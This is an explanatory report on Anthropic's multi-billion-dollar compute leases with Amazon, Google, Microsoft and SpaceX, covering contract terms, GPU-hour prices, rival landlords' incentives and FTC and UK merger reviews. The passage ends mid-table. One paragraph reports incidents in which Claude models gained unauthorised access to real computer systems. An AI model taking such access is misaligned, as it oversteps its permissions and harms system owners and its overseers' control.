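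The three companies' future financing is also small compared with the rent Anthropic will pay them. If Anthropic drew all of Amazon's $15 billion, Amazon's total investment would be about $28 billion, roughly a quarter of the minimum rent it will receive. The share is similar for Google, excluding its investments before 2026, and about a ninth for Microsoft. Anthropic will have to get most of the rent from customers or other investors.

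Some of the terms are circular, though. Amazon makes its financing available in steps of $5 billion as the companies reach milestones for computing capacity, so Anthropic can draw more money as it uses more of Amazon's machines. Google's financing depends partly on Anthropic's revenue, which is a more ordinary condition for an investor to set.

Rijo explains that Broadcom, which isn't a rival developer, will go further than either by accepting up to $42 billion of notes instead of cash for the rent on its chips. Anthropic receives no cash from the notes and can use them only to put off paying Broadcom, normally at 9% interest.

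The rising value of Amazon's stake in Anthropic now matters more to Amazon than the rent. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that Amazon valued its holding at $238.7 billion at the end of September. This is more than twice the minimum Anthropic must spend with Amazon over ten years, and about eighteen times the $13 billion in the table. These valuations are uncertain. Amazon values its remaining notes at $146.2 billion, while Anthropic values them at $130.5 billion.

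### What several kinds of chip do for a tenant

Anthropic runs its models on Trainium, TPUs and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. It told investors that it manages this capacity "as a single, fungible pool", meaning it can shift work from one kind of chip to another.

The trained parameters are easy to move. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 500 billion parameters takes up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. Getting the model to run well on the new chips takes more work. Accelerators differ in their instructions, memory and networks, so engineers have to rewrite the routines that do most of the arithmetic and change how the model is divided among the chips. They also have to check that small differences in rounding haven't made the model's answers worse. Moving an unfinished training run is riskier than moving a finished model, because a subtle error can spoil weeks of training before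 anyone notices.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the cost of moving a single model, but it told investors that the software it uses to assign work to different chips took "years of significant investment" to build (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). That investment is largely a fixed cost, and it makes each later move cheaper.

Reducing the cost of moving work between cloud providers helps Anthropic negotiate even if it doesn't move. Suppose Google would charge $1 billion for some work that Anthropic now does on Amazon's chips, and moving the work would cost $200 million. Amazon could charge almost $1.2 billion before Anthropic would save money by moving. If better software reduced the cost of moving to $20 million, Amazon could charge only about $1.02 billion.

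But this works only if Google has chips to spare. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, which it said cost significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. This was one of the main reasons it made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter. When short-term compute is that expensive, a company renting out its chips can charge a high price too.

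The minimum payments weaken Anthropic's bargaining position further. If it is spending no more than the minimum with Amazon, moving work to Google saves it nothing, because it still owes Amazon the difference. On Sean's averages, the three minimums come to about $34 billion a year, roughly half of everything due in the year after September. Anthropic can therefore use its choice of chips to bargain over additional capacity and future contracts, but much less over the contracts it has already signed, and the one with Amazon runs until 2036.

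The choice of chip also affects how many companies Anthropic can rent from. It can rent Nvidia GPUs from Microsoft, SpaceX and many specialist suppliers, but only Amazon rents out Trainium. Anthropic is not tied to Amazon because Claude can run on other chips. Anthropic also leases some TPUs from a financing company whose debt Broadcom largely guarantees, so it can use Google's chips without renting them from Google.

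Anthropic plans to do more of this through a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which partners will secure the land and power and manage the data centres, and Anthropic will lease compute from them. Forlini describes the programme as a way to depend less on competitors. The programme will take years, and Anthropic will still need other companies to build the sites and make the chips.

### What Anthropic told investors about its suppliers

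According to Forlini, Anthropic warned in its registration statement, which has to describe the main risks to the business, that its cloud suppliers also compete with it and may put their own computing needs first. Anthropic added that these suppliers could learn about its business and use that knowledge against it, a concern that competition authorities share.

Companies list many risks in these filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Mowshowitz considers most of the text boilerplate. The warning is therefore not evidence that a supplier has ever mistreated Anthropic. But the risk that suppliers will serve themselves first is real, because Google starts its capacity planning with DeepMind.

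A cloud provider could hurt Anthropic without breaking a contract by declining to sell it extra capacity, or by offering that capacity later than Anthropic needs it. Outsiders would find it hard to tell this from an ordinary shortage. Microsoft, for example, told investors in October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from others was arriving late, according to Sean. Nothing suggests that Microsoft was targeting Anthropic.

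### Whether shareholders want their rival to succeed

Amazon has a clear financial reason to treat Anthropic well. If its holding in Anthropic lost 5% of its value, Amazon would be about $12 billion poorer on paper, more than the average annual minimum rent. Charging Anthropic slightly more, or withholding chips to help Amazon's own models, would lose Amazon more than it gained if it did even modest damage to Claude.

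Google's incentives are more mixed because Gemini competes with Claude. Suppose Google owns 15% of Anthropic, roughly the most it is allowed to own, and a customer's switch from Gemini to Claude shifts $100 of profit from Google to Anthropic. Google recovers $15 through its stake, plus whatever it earns from the extra rent, so it probably still loses. If the customer switches from ChatGPT instead, Google gains the same $15 and loses little, except perhaps some rent from OpenAI. Google therefore has a reason to want Anthropic to win customers from OpenAI, but not from Google.

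The same reasoning applies to Microsoft and OpenAI, with larger numbers. Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI and has pledged up to $5 billion to Anthropic, so it would presumably rather see OpenAI win. Amazon has invested heavily in both developers, so it gains when either grows and has less reason to care which one wins than an investor in only one of them would.

The cloud providers that hold shares in Anthropic can't use them to run the company. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares, held mainly by strategic business partners, that carries almost no voting rights. A company owned by the founders gets 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust generally chooses a majority of the board. Amazon's ownership is capped at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, but each investor can waive its own cap, which weakens the protection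 for Anthropic. Amazon's cap also doesn't limit its gains, because it still holds notes with a face value of $6.2 billion that rise in value with the company. It kept these as notes because converting them into shares would have taken it over the cap.

These financial interests help explain why Google and Amazon keep supplying a competitor with the compute to build better models. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, with most of it going to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. Google is therefore helping to fund and host some of the work on models that will compete with Gemini.

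### What having several landlords changes

None of the three could stop Anthropic's work as completely as Microsoft could have stopped OpenAI's in 2023. If Amazon cut Anthropic off, Claude could keep running on the other suppliers' chips, but Anthropic would probably have to ration customers' use and postpone training, because capacity is so scarce that the others couldn't quickly replace several gigawatts. Each large supplier can still do serious harm. They also compete for the same chips, memory and electricity, so a shortage could make all of them less generous at once.

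Amazon, Google and Microsoft could also gain power over Anthropic if its growth slowed. This isn't an immediate danger, because in September Anthropic had enough cash and short-term investments to cover the following year's payments almost twice over. But its ability to make later payments depends on its business continuing to grow. If it couldn't make its minimum payments, it would have to ask the three companies for easier terms, and they could ask for concessions such as more shares, a longer contract or better access to its models. They would need Anthropic's money much less than it needed their machines. Cape Fear Advisors puts the yearly commitment at about 4.1% of revenue for Alphabet, 2.1% for Microsoft and 1.5% for Amazon.

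As with OpenAI, Anthropic is hard to monitor through its cloud providers because each sees only its own part of the work. Anthropic's software can also move work between them, so if Amazon sees a large job end, it may not be able to tell whether Anthropic has finished it or moved it to Google's chips. The public knows even less, as Alphabet and Microsoft don't name Anthropic in their 2026 securities filings, and Alphabet refers only to "a private company".

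## SpaceX's leases to Anthropic and Google

SpaceX received no shares in Anthropic or Google when it rented machines to them, so its only return is the rent. The two leases are therefore simpler cases for working out when supplying a rival is worthwhile than Anthropic's contracts with its own shareholders.

### The lease to Anthropic

On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, xAI's older data centre in Memphis. The deal would give it more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs within the month. That day Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limits of Claude Code, its programming tool, on most paid plans, and stopped lowering some subscribers' limits at busy times. According to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company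 had planned for tenfold growth a year, but that revenue and usage had grown at an 80-fold annualised rate in the first quarter.

Anthropic did not disclose the price or end date, but SpaceX did on 20 May, in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. According to the passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026 while SpaceX brought the capacity into service. Either company could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Payments over the whole term would total nearly $45 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

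The fee also paid for machines at Colossus 2, the newer site where SpaceX was training Grok 5. Anthropic's Tom Brown said the company would add GB200 chips there throughout June, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. The GB200 is newer than the Nvidia H100 and H200 chips that make up most of Colossus 1.

SpaceX then revised its description. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the two companies' filings and found that SpaceX, in its final prospectus of 12 June, put the capacity at about 325,000 GPUs across both sites and said notice could be given only after an initial three months. It isn't clear whether the companies had changed the contract by then or SpaceX was just describing it more fully.

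### Three years or six months

Musk described a much shorter deal on 28 May, writing on X that SpaceX had "not committed to leasing Colossus for years" and that the arrangement was a 180-day lease (Business Insider, *Elon Musk Says SpaceX Only Has 180-Day Agreement With Anthropic*, 2026).

Both descriptions can be true. The lease could last as little as about 180 days, made up of three months without an exit and 90 days of notice, or as long as until May 2029. But SpaceX would earn much less from the shortest lease. If either company had given notice at the first opportunity, in early August, the lease would have ended in early November, and SpaceX would have collected four months of the full fee and two of the reduced one, between $5 billion and $7.5 billion in total. The difference mattered a lot to people deciding whether to buy SpaceX shares, because the lease would bring in $15 billion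 a year at the full rate, and SpaceX's entire revenue in 2025 was $18.7 billion.

According to Musk, the short term of Anthropic's lease was SpaceX's idea. He wrote in June that he had thought "we might need the compute back at some point" (Stocktwits, *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*).

The 90-day exit clause also helped SpaceX keep the contracts private. US securities rules require a company to file even an ordinary commercial contract if its business is "substantially dependent" on it. The day after Musk's post, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the Anthropic agreements. SpaceX's lawyers answered that the company did not depend on them. They wrote that either side could leave on 90 days' notice, and that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for SpaceX's own models. Cape Fear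 Advisors points out that this argument rests on the exit clause. Because SpaceX did not file the agreements, most of what outsiders know about them comes from the companies' own summaries.

### The larger lease of October

By autumn the lease had more than doubled. IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026) reports that in September Reuters saw a draft of Anthropic's registration statement that put the maximum at $84.5 billion. The version Anthropic filed on 26 October put it at $120.5 billion. Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, in December. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) explains that the $120.5 billion is a ceiling, and that under certain conditions the amount can shrink or the companies can cancel.

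The minimum term also got longer. There are now at least two agreements. Neither company can give notice before January 2027 under one and March 2027 under the other, so the earliest exits are in early April and at the end of May. If the machines arrive on schedule, Anthropic will owe about $12 billion for December to March alone, more than the whole lease guaranteed under the June terms.

Anthropic probably intends to stop renting from SpaceX eventually. It has told investors that it plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its dedicated sites open. In *Anthropic, Amended*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) expects SpaceX to be the first supplier Anthropic drops, because the monthly bill is higher than the average for any other contract Anthropic names and because Anthropic can end the lease. This is the newsletter's reading of the filing, and Anthropic hasn't announced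 any such plan. SpaceX could also end the lease before Anthropic has a replacement, since it can give notice from January, months before much of the new capacity is due, and the 90-day notice period is too short to build a data centre of this size.

### The lease to Google

SpaceX signed its contract with Google on 5 June. Robonomics' *SpaceX S-1 Full Analysis* (2026), a post by an investor, quotes the terms from the amended prospectus. Google pays $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029, after a period at a lower fee while SpaceX added capacity. In return it gets about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, along with ordinary processors, memory and other components. Over 33 months that comes to just over $30 billion. The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026) gives the starting date as October 2025, which is a misprint, since the companies signed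 eight months after that. (The $38.7 billion in the headline is in Singapore dollars.)

| | Anthropic, June terms | Anthropic, October terms | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion from December | $920 million |
| Runs until | May 2029 | Some time in 2029 | June 2029 |
| Most SpaceX can earn | About $45 billion | $120.5 billion | About $30 billion |
| First possible notice | August 2026 | January and March 2027 | January 2027 |
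| First possible exit | November 2026 | April and end of May 2027 | April 2027 |

Google could also terminate the contract if SpaceX failed to provide access to the chips by 30 September, after a one-month grace period. SpaceX seems to have delivered, because Kowalski (*Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*, 2026) describes Google as already paying the full $920 million in late November. Anthropic had less need of such a clause for Colossus 1, which was already running.

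According to the prospectus, Google keeps ownership of its content, AI models and data. As written, the lease therefore spreads only computing power, and Google already had more of that than almost anyone.

Google is also a SpaceX shareholder. It owned 6.11% at the end of 2025 and probably about 5% after SpaceX merged with xAI, by Bloomberg's calculation in The Straits Times. Unlike in the equity-linked deals, the tenant owns part of the landlord. The stake amounts to only a small discount on the rent, because Google's share of SpaceX's profit is about $5 in every $100. But Google signed a week before the final prospectus, and SpaceX was hoping for a valuation of around $1.75 trillion. If the contract raised that valuation by 1%, Google's shares would have gained about $875 million, nearly a month's rent. Alderson lists this among his reasons for suspicion.

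SpaceX also has a smaller tenant, Reflection AI, an American company that develops models and releases them openly. Reflection pays $150 million a month, according to Robonomics.

### The price of a GPU-hour

Dividing each monthly fee by the number of chips and the roughly 730 hours in a month gives a rough price per GPU-hour. The 110,000 chips Google rents provide 80.3 million GPU-hours a month, so it pays about $11.50 for each. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for the 220,000 chips at Colossus 1, which provide 160.6 million GPU-hours at about $7.80 each.

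The second figure is too high, because the fee also covers chips at Colossus 2. With the 325,000 GPUs in the final prospectus, the price falls to about $5.30, which is still an average across very different machines. Both fees also include storage, networking and other equipment. Both prices are for each hour a chip is available, so a tenant that keeps its chips busy only half the time pays twice as much for each hour of useful work.

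Much of the price gap between Anthropic's and Google's leases probably comes from the chips. Alderson suspects that Google got GB200s while Anthropic got mostly H100s and H200s. Robonomics found GB200s on offer elsewhere for about $9 to $10.50 an hour without a long contract. Google therefore seems to be paying slightly more than the public price, even though it is one of the world's largest buyers of computing equipment. It may be paying extra for speed or for the right to leave in 2027.

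Better chips probably don't explain the whole difference. Robonomics assumes that Colossus 1 holds 200,000 older chips and 30,000 GB200s, which would leave 95,000 newer ones for Anthropic at Colossus 2. If Anthropic paid Google's rate for all 125,000 newer chips, it would pay about $1.05 billion a month for them. That would leave about $200 million of its monthly payment for the 200,000 older chips, or $1.40 an hour each, which looks very cheap during a shortage. Anthropic therefore probably pays less than Google for similar hardware, although this conclusion depends heavily on a guess about which chips are where.

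The October fee of $3.1 billion a month is even harder to interpret without a chip count. It would rent about 370,000 GPUs at Google's price, or about 800,000 at Anthropic's earlier average price.

### Taking the compute back if Claude harms humanity

In February 2026 Musk called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil". In May he explained why he was now renting the company a data centre, writing that he had spent time with its senior staff and "no one set off my evil detector", according to Morningstar. He added that SpaceX would "reserve the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity" (Willison, 2026, *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*).

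The published terms contain no such right. SpaceX's prospectus and Anthropic's registration statement both describe an exit on 90 days' notice for any reason, and the summaries of them don't mention harm. The full agreements could still contain a clause about harm. Cloud providers commonly reserve the right to suspend customers who break their acceptable use rules, and Musk may have had something like that in mind. He may also have been overstating the ordinary exit clause.

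If there is no separate clause, the threat was weakest when SpaceX could not give notice, which was during the first three months and again from whenever the companies amended the agreements until January 2027. After that, SpaceX can give 90 days' notice without showing harm or any other reason. But 90 days is a long time to wait if an AI system is doing something dangerous. SpaceX runs the power and the network, so it could presumably switch the machines off within hours and argue about damages afterwards.

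Musk doesn't say in his posts who would decide that Claude had harmed humanity, or on what evidence. Willison assumes that Musk would decide personally, and calls this a new kind of supply-chain risk for Anthropic. The worry is fair because Musk went from calling the company's AI evil to renting it 220,000 GPUs in about three months, and he says a series of meetings changed his mind. SpaceX could have handed the decision to an expert panel, as Microsoft and OpenAI did for claims of artificial general intelligence, but neither SpaceX nor Anthropic has mentioned one.

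A public regulator, by contrast, normally applies a rule that existed before the case, has to give reasons, and can lose in court. The rule would also cover Grok. Musk controls a company that competes with Anthropic, and he hasn't said who would take the compute away if Grok caused the harm. SpaceX would also have trouble detecting harm, because it probably can't see what Claude is doing for a particular customer. It might first learn of a disaster from the news.

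The statement's defenders could reply that a private check is better than none. SpaceX doesn't have to wait for a legislature to act, and it has a lot of leverage. In the third quarter of 2026 it received $5.03 billion from an unnamed "Customer B", which Bloomberg has reported is Anthropic, according to Cape Fear Advisors. If Bloomberg is right, about half of Anthropic's $9.86 billion bill for compute and infrastructure that quarter went to SpaceX. SpaceX's share of Anthropic's computing power is smaller, because short-term compute costs more. Losing that compute would not shut Claude down, but it would hurt Anthropic far more than losing a minor supplier.

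The condition has already had something like a test. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It's debatable whether such break-ins "harm humanity", but there's no sign that SpaceX threatened to take back any compute, and by October it had agreed to rent Anthropic much more. Customer B accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue that quarter, so acting on the condition would have been expensive unless another tenant was waiting.

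Musk has also said SpaceX could take the machines back for a commercial reason, if capacity became "super tight", according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Warns SpaceX Could Pull Back Anthropic’s $45B AI Compute Deal*. Since the exit clause requires no reason, outsiders might never learn whether SpaceX had ended the lease to protect people or to train Grok.

### When leasing to a rival pays

A landlord that competes with its tenant gives up two things when it leases out machines. It loses whatever it would have earned by using them itself, and it loses the profit that a stronger rival takes from it. Leasing pays if the rent is larger than both together:

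R > V + s × L

Here R is the monthly rent minus any extra cost of serving a tenant, and V is the monthly value to the landlord of using the machines for its own models. L is the profit the landlord would lose each month if the rival had this capacity rather than going without it, and s is the share of the capacity that the rival could not have found elsewhere. If Anthropic could have rented the same chips elsewhere the next day, s would be zero.

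Suppose SpaceX could have made $200 million a month by using the machines Anthropic rents for Grok instead, and Anthropic could have found a fifth of the capacity elsewhere, so that s is 0.8. With rent of $1.25 billion a month, SpaceX should refuse only if L is more than about $1.3 billion a month. The extra costs barely change this threshold. Alderson estimates that a year's electricity for 300 megawatts costs about $160 million in Tennessee, roughly 1% of the annual rent, and SpaceX would also need electricity if it used the machines itself.

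SpaceX's accounts suggest that L was well below that. Its AI business had revenue of $7.6 billion in the third quarter (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). Subtracting Customer B's payments leaves less than $2.6 billion, or about $860 million a month, which still includes rent from other tenants and sales from Cursor, a coding company that SpaceX bought. Even if a stronger Claude had eliminated all of this remaining revenue, SpaceX would have lost less than the $1.68 billion a month that Customer B was paying by then.

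This comparison leaves out the future, when a frontier model is supposed to produce most of its value. If Musk thought Grok had a good chance of leading the field within a few years, V and L would both be much larger than today's revenue, and no plausible rent would cover them. The 90-day exit somewhat reduces the risk to SpaceX, because it can take the machines back if Grok improves, but Anthropic would still keep any customers it had won and any models it had trained in the meantime.

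### How the reported reasons fit

Most explanations for the Colossus 1 lease are reasons why V was low. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that SpaceX had trouble with latency, the delay in passing data, when it connected the site to its other data centres, and that the mixture of chips made this worse. Both problems matter much more in training, where fast chips have to wait for slow ones, than in answering customers' requests. The site could therefore be worth far more to Anthropic than to SpaceX.

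SpaceX had also moved its training to Colossus 2, and Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, told Axios that Colossus 1 had capacity "that Grok's user base never grew into". Axios also cites a report by The Information that SpaceX was using only 11% of its chips' potential. As Axios notes, it's unclear how much of that low figure reflects weak demand. Software that uses busy chips inefficiently would also produce a low figure.

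Some of Colossus 1 may have been in use. The night before the announcement, xAI told developers that it would retire eight Grok models on 15 May, and Willison wondered whether those models had been running on it. If they had, SpaceX shut down a working service to make room for a rival's, which suggests it didn't value that service highly.

The leases at Colossus 2 are harder to explain this way. SpaceX had chosen the site for its own training, and Robonomics estimates that after the June contract with Google, tenants were renting about 205,000 of its 550,000 GPUs. SpaceX must have had some use for those GPUs itself. The high price partly explains why it leased them, since Google is paying $11.50 an hour for each chip. SpaceX was also still building, and IT之家 reported that it aimed to have more than a million GPUs running by the end of the year. If new machines arrive every month, leasing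 out a block of them only delays SpaceX's own projects.

SpaceX had already paid for Colossus 1, so any rent above the value of its own use was a gain. When it builds a new site to lease out, the rent also has to cover construction. Alderson puts the cost of the sites at around $40 billion and calculates that the two leases would bring in that much in about 18 months at the June rates. Neither tenant had promised to stay that long, so SpaceX is betting that they will stay or that others will replace them.

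SpaceX's stock-market listing temporarily made the rent more valuable to the company. According to Axios, leasing out Colossus 1 spared SpaceX a multibillion-dollar write-down of unused chips just before it sold shares, and let it go public with Anthropic as a customer. This may well explain why the deal came together in May. But it can't be the main reason for the lease today, because SpaceX agreed to the biggest increases after the listing, when it no longer had an offering to promote.

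Musk's feud with OpenAI would lower L. He was suing the company when he made the deal, and Ben Pouladian, a technology market researcher, described the logic as "Enemy of my enemy is a compute partner". If Claude wins most of its new customers from ChatGPT, Grok loses little. Musk might also have accepted a lower rent to hurt OpenAI, though he doesn't seem to have needed to at these prices.

In May, Anthropic was rationing its customers' usage, so it probably could not have replaced most of Colossus 1 quickly, and s was close to 1. A refusal by SpaceX would have hurt Claude most then, but the same shortage of compute let SpaceX charge a very high rent. As Anthropic's new capacity from Amazon and Google arrives, a refusal will do less damage to Claude, and Anthropic will be willing to pay less.

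### SpaceX in November 2026

Musk now seems to judge SpaceX's chips mainly by comparing R with V. According to a New York Times report based on three people familiar with the matter, he told staff that SpaceX was falling behind in AI, and that what matters is how much money each chip earns, not how SpaceX's models score on benchmarks (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI*). He also reportedly renamed the engineers' group chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete" (IBTimes UK, 2026, *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat*). He may have meant to goad them into doing better. *'Sell compute because we can’t compete'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that he made wasting GPUs a firing offence and sidelined Grok Imagine, which generates images and video.

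If SpaceX applies this standard strictly, it could become a weaker and weaker competitor. Every chip it leases out leaves fewer for Grok. If Grok falls further behind, the next chip is worth less to SpaceX for its own use, a rival has less profit to take from it, and leasing becomes more attractive. SpaceX hasn't gone that far, and it could stop if Grok 5 turned out well. But within weeks, its leases had expanded from surplus capacity at an old site to the site where it trains its best models.

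Udinmwen and Faisal both report that rent from Anthropic and Google already brings in more than half of SpaceX's revenue. This is probably a little early. In the third quarter the whole AI business, including Grok and Cursor, made up 52% of revenue. At the full rates the two tenants will pay about $12 billion a quarter, which would be around 56% if the rest of SpaceX's revenue stayed the same. (Faisal gives Google's fee as roughly $800 million a month, but SpaceX's own filing has $920 million.)

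At that point SpaceX will struggle to argue, as it did in June, that it doesn't depend on these contracts. Its best argument would be that it could easily find other tenants, and Musk says that Google wants more capacity. But Kowalski notes that Google will be free to give notice in January. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Musk has also claimed that lenders have almost stopped financing companies whose only substantial revenue comes from AI data centres. He has an obvious interest in people believing this, but if he's right, some of the suppliers that Anthropic hopes will replace SpaceX may never finish building, and SpaceX could ask for a higher rent when the notice periods open.

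## What competition authorities found in these partnerships

Two years before SpaceX rented any machines to Anthropic, competition authorities were studying the deals in which Microsoft, Amazon and Google both supplied an AI developer and invested in it. The authorities could demand internal documents, so they learned much that the companies had not announced, especially about what cloud providers find out from the developers that rent from them. None of the authorities that finished their reviews ordered changes to the deals.

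### The FTC's study

In January 2024 the FTC, which enforces US antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to hand over their agreements and explain why they had made them. They had 45 days to respond. The FTC used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it require companies to provide information for a study of their industry, even if it doesn't suspect anyone of breaking the law.

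According to the FTC, the cloud providers in the three partnerships it studied (Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google each with Anthropic) had invested more than $20 billion in total. Google invested the least, $2.55 billion.

FTC staff published their findings on 17 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. They blacked out many names and figures to protect trade secrets, and they often wrote that "at least one" partnership had a certain term, so readers can't tell which of Amazon, Google and Microsoft it applied to. Staff did not judge whether anyone had acted illegally. They would have needed evidence from other companies in the market to assess the effect on competition, but they had collected documents only from the five companies in these partnerships.

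### What the landlords received

All three companies renting out compute were also developing their own models. At least one hoped its partner would help it catch up, and described the partnership in an internal document as a "bridge" until its own model was competitive. In another document, executives at one of the companies agreed that it made little sense to pay for generative AI twice, once through the partner and once in-house. Both attitudes harm competition, because a company that sees the partnership as a bridge may use what it learns to replace its partner, and a company that does not want to pay twice may stop competing with its partner.

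FTC staff found that some compute providers had access to their partners' methods as well as their models. One provider's early plans included sharing "pretraining algorithmic insights", meaning better methods for the first and largest stage of training. Such methods can be as valuable as hardware, because a provider that learns to train an equally good model with half the compute has in effect doubled the size of its cluster.

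Much of this knowledge is hard to write down, so engineers placed inside the other company also helped pass it on. One of the five companies called them "the primary vehicle" for transferring technology and intellectual property. Another document described plans for senior engineers and data scientists to work with the partner on new model designs and on making models answer faster.

Cloud providers also saw how the businesses of developers renting from them were doing. At least one provider received weekly revenue figures and customer numbers for the developer's own API. A cloud provider can see what a developer spends with it, but wouldn't normally know how much the developer earns from customers elsewhere. In at least one case, the contract required the developer to share such information.

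The tenants' forecasts helped landlords plan their data centres and design their chips. One landlord wrote that its partnership gave it a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". A company that has to order chips and secure electricity years ahead can save billions by knowing what a leading developer will want. This knowledge gives the landlord an advantage over other cloud providers as well as over its tenant.

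At least one company that rented compute to an AI developer had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. A model trained on a stronger model's answers can pick up some of its abilities for much less than it cost to develop them. AI developers usually forbid customers to build competing models this way, so this company was getting something ordinary customers could not. Staff don't say whether it carried out the plan.

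The AI developers got more than money and computing power from these partnerships. Some received much larger discounts than cloud providers advertise, although agency staff couldn't compare them with the discounts other large customers negotiate privately. The cloud providers' engineers also helped developers fix technical problems. At least one developer sought training data from its cloud provider's own products, which may hold large amounts of text and images that aren't available on the public web.

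Cloud providers also learn about developers outside these partnerships. When a developer sells models through a provider's platform, the provider can see which ones are popular, even if the developer rents its computers elsewhere. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each run a platform where cloud customers can choose among many companies' models, including the provider's own. Microsoft's platform offered nearly 1,700 models in 2024. At least one of the three providers tracked how often customers used its models compared with other companies' models and based business decisions on the results.

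Under at least one partnership, the developer could not release a model itself before putting it on the cloud provider's platform, or keep a much better version for its own customers. Such a term protects the provider's sales but removes one of the developer's main ways of competing with the provider for customers.

### What the staff feared, and the two commissioners who disagreed

FTC staff worried that the partnerships could lead to foreclosure, in which a company harms a competitor by refusing to supply something the competitor needs or by supplying it on worse terms. A cloud provider with a stake in one AI developer might keep chips from that developer's rivals. Staff had some evidence that smaller companies were already losing out, though the chip shortage alone could have caused this. In 2023 one cloud provider wrote that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed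 GPUs for short periods and couldn't commit to long contracts. A cloud provider also complained in an internal document that a few large customers with steep discounts were hoarding scarce GPUs.

The largest developers have not been shut out in this way since. Amazon, Google and Microsoft now each supply both OpenAI and Anthropic. It's harder to say how small developers have fared. OpenAI and Anthropic's long-term contracts take up a lot of capacity, but by December 2026 some startups had more servers than they needed.

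Staff feared the same kind of concentration in talent, because few people know how to train the largest models. They pointed to three deals in 2024 that brought the heads of AI startups into the cloud providers' own AI work: Microsoft's with Inflection, Google's with Character.ai and Amazon's with Adept. None of these startups was in the partnerships staff studied, so the deals show that the cloud providers badly wanted skilled people, but not that the partnerships led to the hiring.

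Staff also warned that the partnerships could make it harder for developers to change compute providers, and the later evidence is mixed. In 2023 Anthropic promised to spend $4 billion with Amazon over five years, or $0.8 billion a year. It has since promised to spend an average of $11 billion a year until 2036. The larger commitment makes it more expensive for Anthropic to leave Amazon, but it hasn't stopped Anthropic from also renting from Google, Microsoft and SpaceX.

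Their last concern was that landlords could use tenants' sensitive information to build competing products. A document from one of the companies described the risk of a landlord "cloning" its partner's research. How likely this is depends on who at the landlord sees the information. If Google Cloud's staff know how many chips Anthropic wants next year but Google DeepMind's researchers do not, the danger to Anthropic is fairly small. The FTC listed as an open question how landlords share information between their cloud, investment and AI teams. No authority seems to have published an answer.

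The five commissioners voted unanimously to release the study, but two Republicans, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, objected to the part containing these warnings. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry, or even about the partnerships themselves, and that staff had admitted this by hedging throughout. Ferguson advised readers to skip the warnings or read them "with tremendous skepticism".

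Ferguson was right that FTC staff were guessing about the future. One of their guesses, that companies renting out compute might refuse to supply their partners' rivals, has not come true for the leading developers. But the findings about what these companies received come from documents and don't depend on forecasts. Ferguson accepted those findings and thought the public deserved to know them. He also wrote that the FTC must make sure large technology companies do not control AI developers to weaken a competitive threat.

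Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shared his objections. She also wanted to know whether contracts between cloud providers and AI developers restrict what the public can say or read through AI products, which the study didn't examine.

The disagreement mattered because control of the FTC was about to change. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs pointed out that Ferguson, who was chair by then, and Holyoak would soon be in the majority. The FTC does not appear to have brought a case against any of the three partnerships since.

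### The British merger reviews

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the deals as possible mergers. It can review a deal even if one company buys only a small part of another, provided the buyer gains enough influence. British law recognises three levels of influence. A company with material influence can affect another's commercial policy, for example by blocking some of its plans. A company with de facto control can decide that policy in practice, and one with a controlling interest also has the legal right to decide it. Moving up a level counts as a new merger.

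In 2024 the CMA could review a deal only if it gave one company influence over the other and either the target had more than £70 million of UK sales or the two companies together supplied at least 25% of some product or service in the UK. The CMA has only four months to refer a completed deal for a full investigation, counted from the deal or from when the important facts came out, whichever is later.

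| Partnership | Decision | Landlord's influence | Why the review ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | 17 May 2024 | Not material | Small stake, contracts too small to create dependency |
| Amazon and Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | Undecided | UK sales and market share too small |
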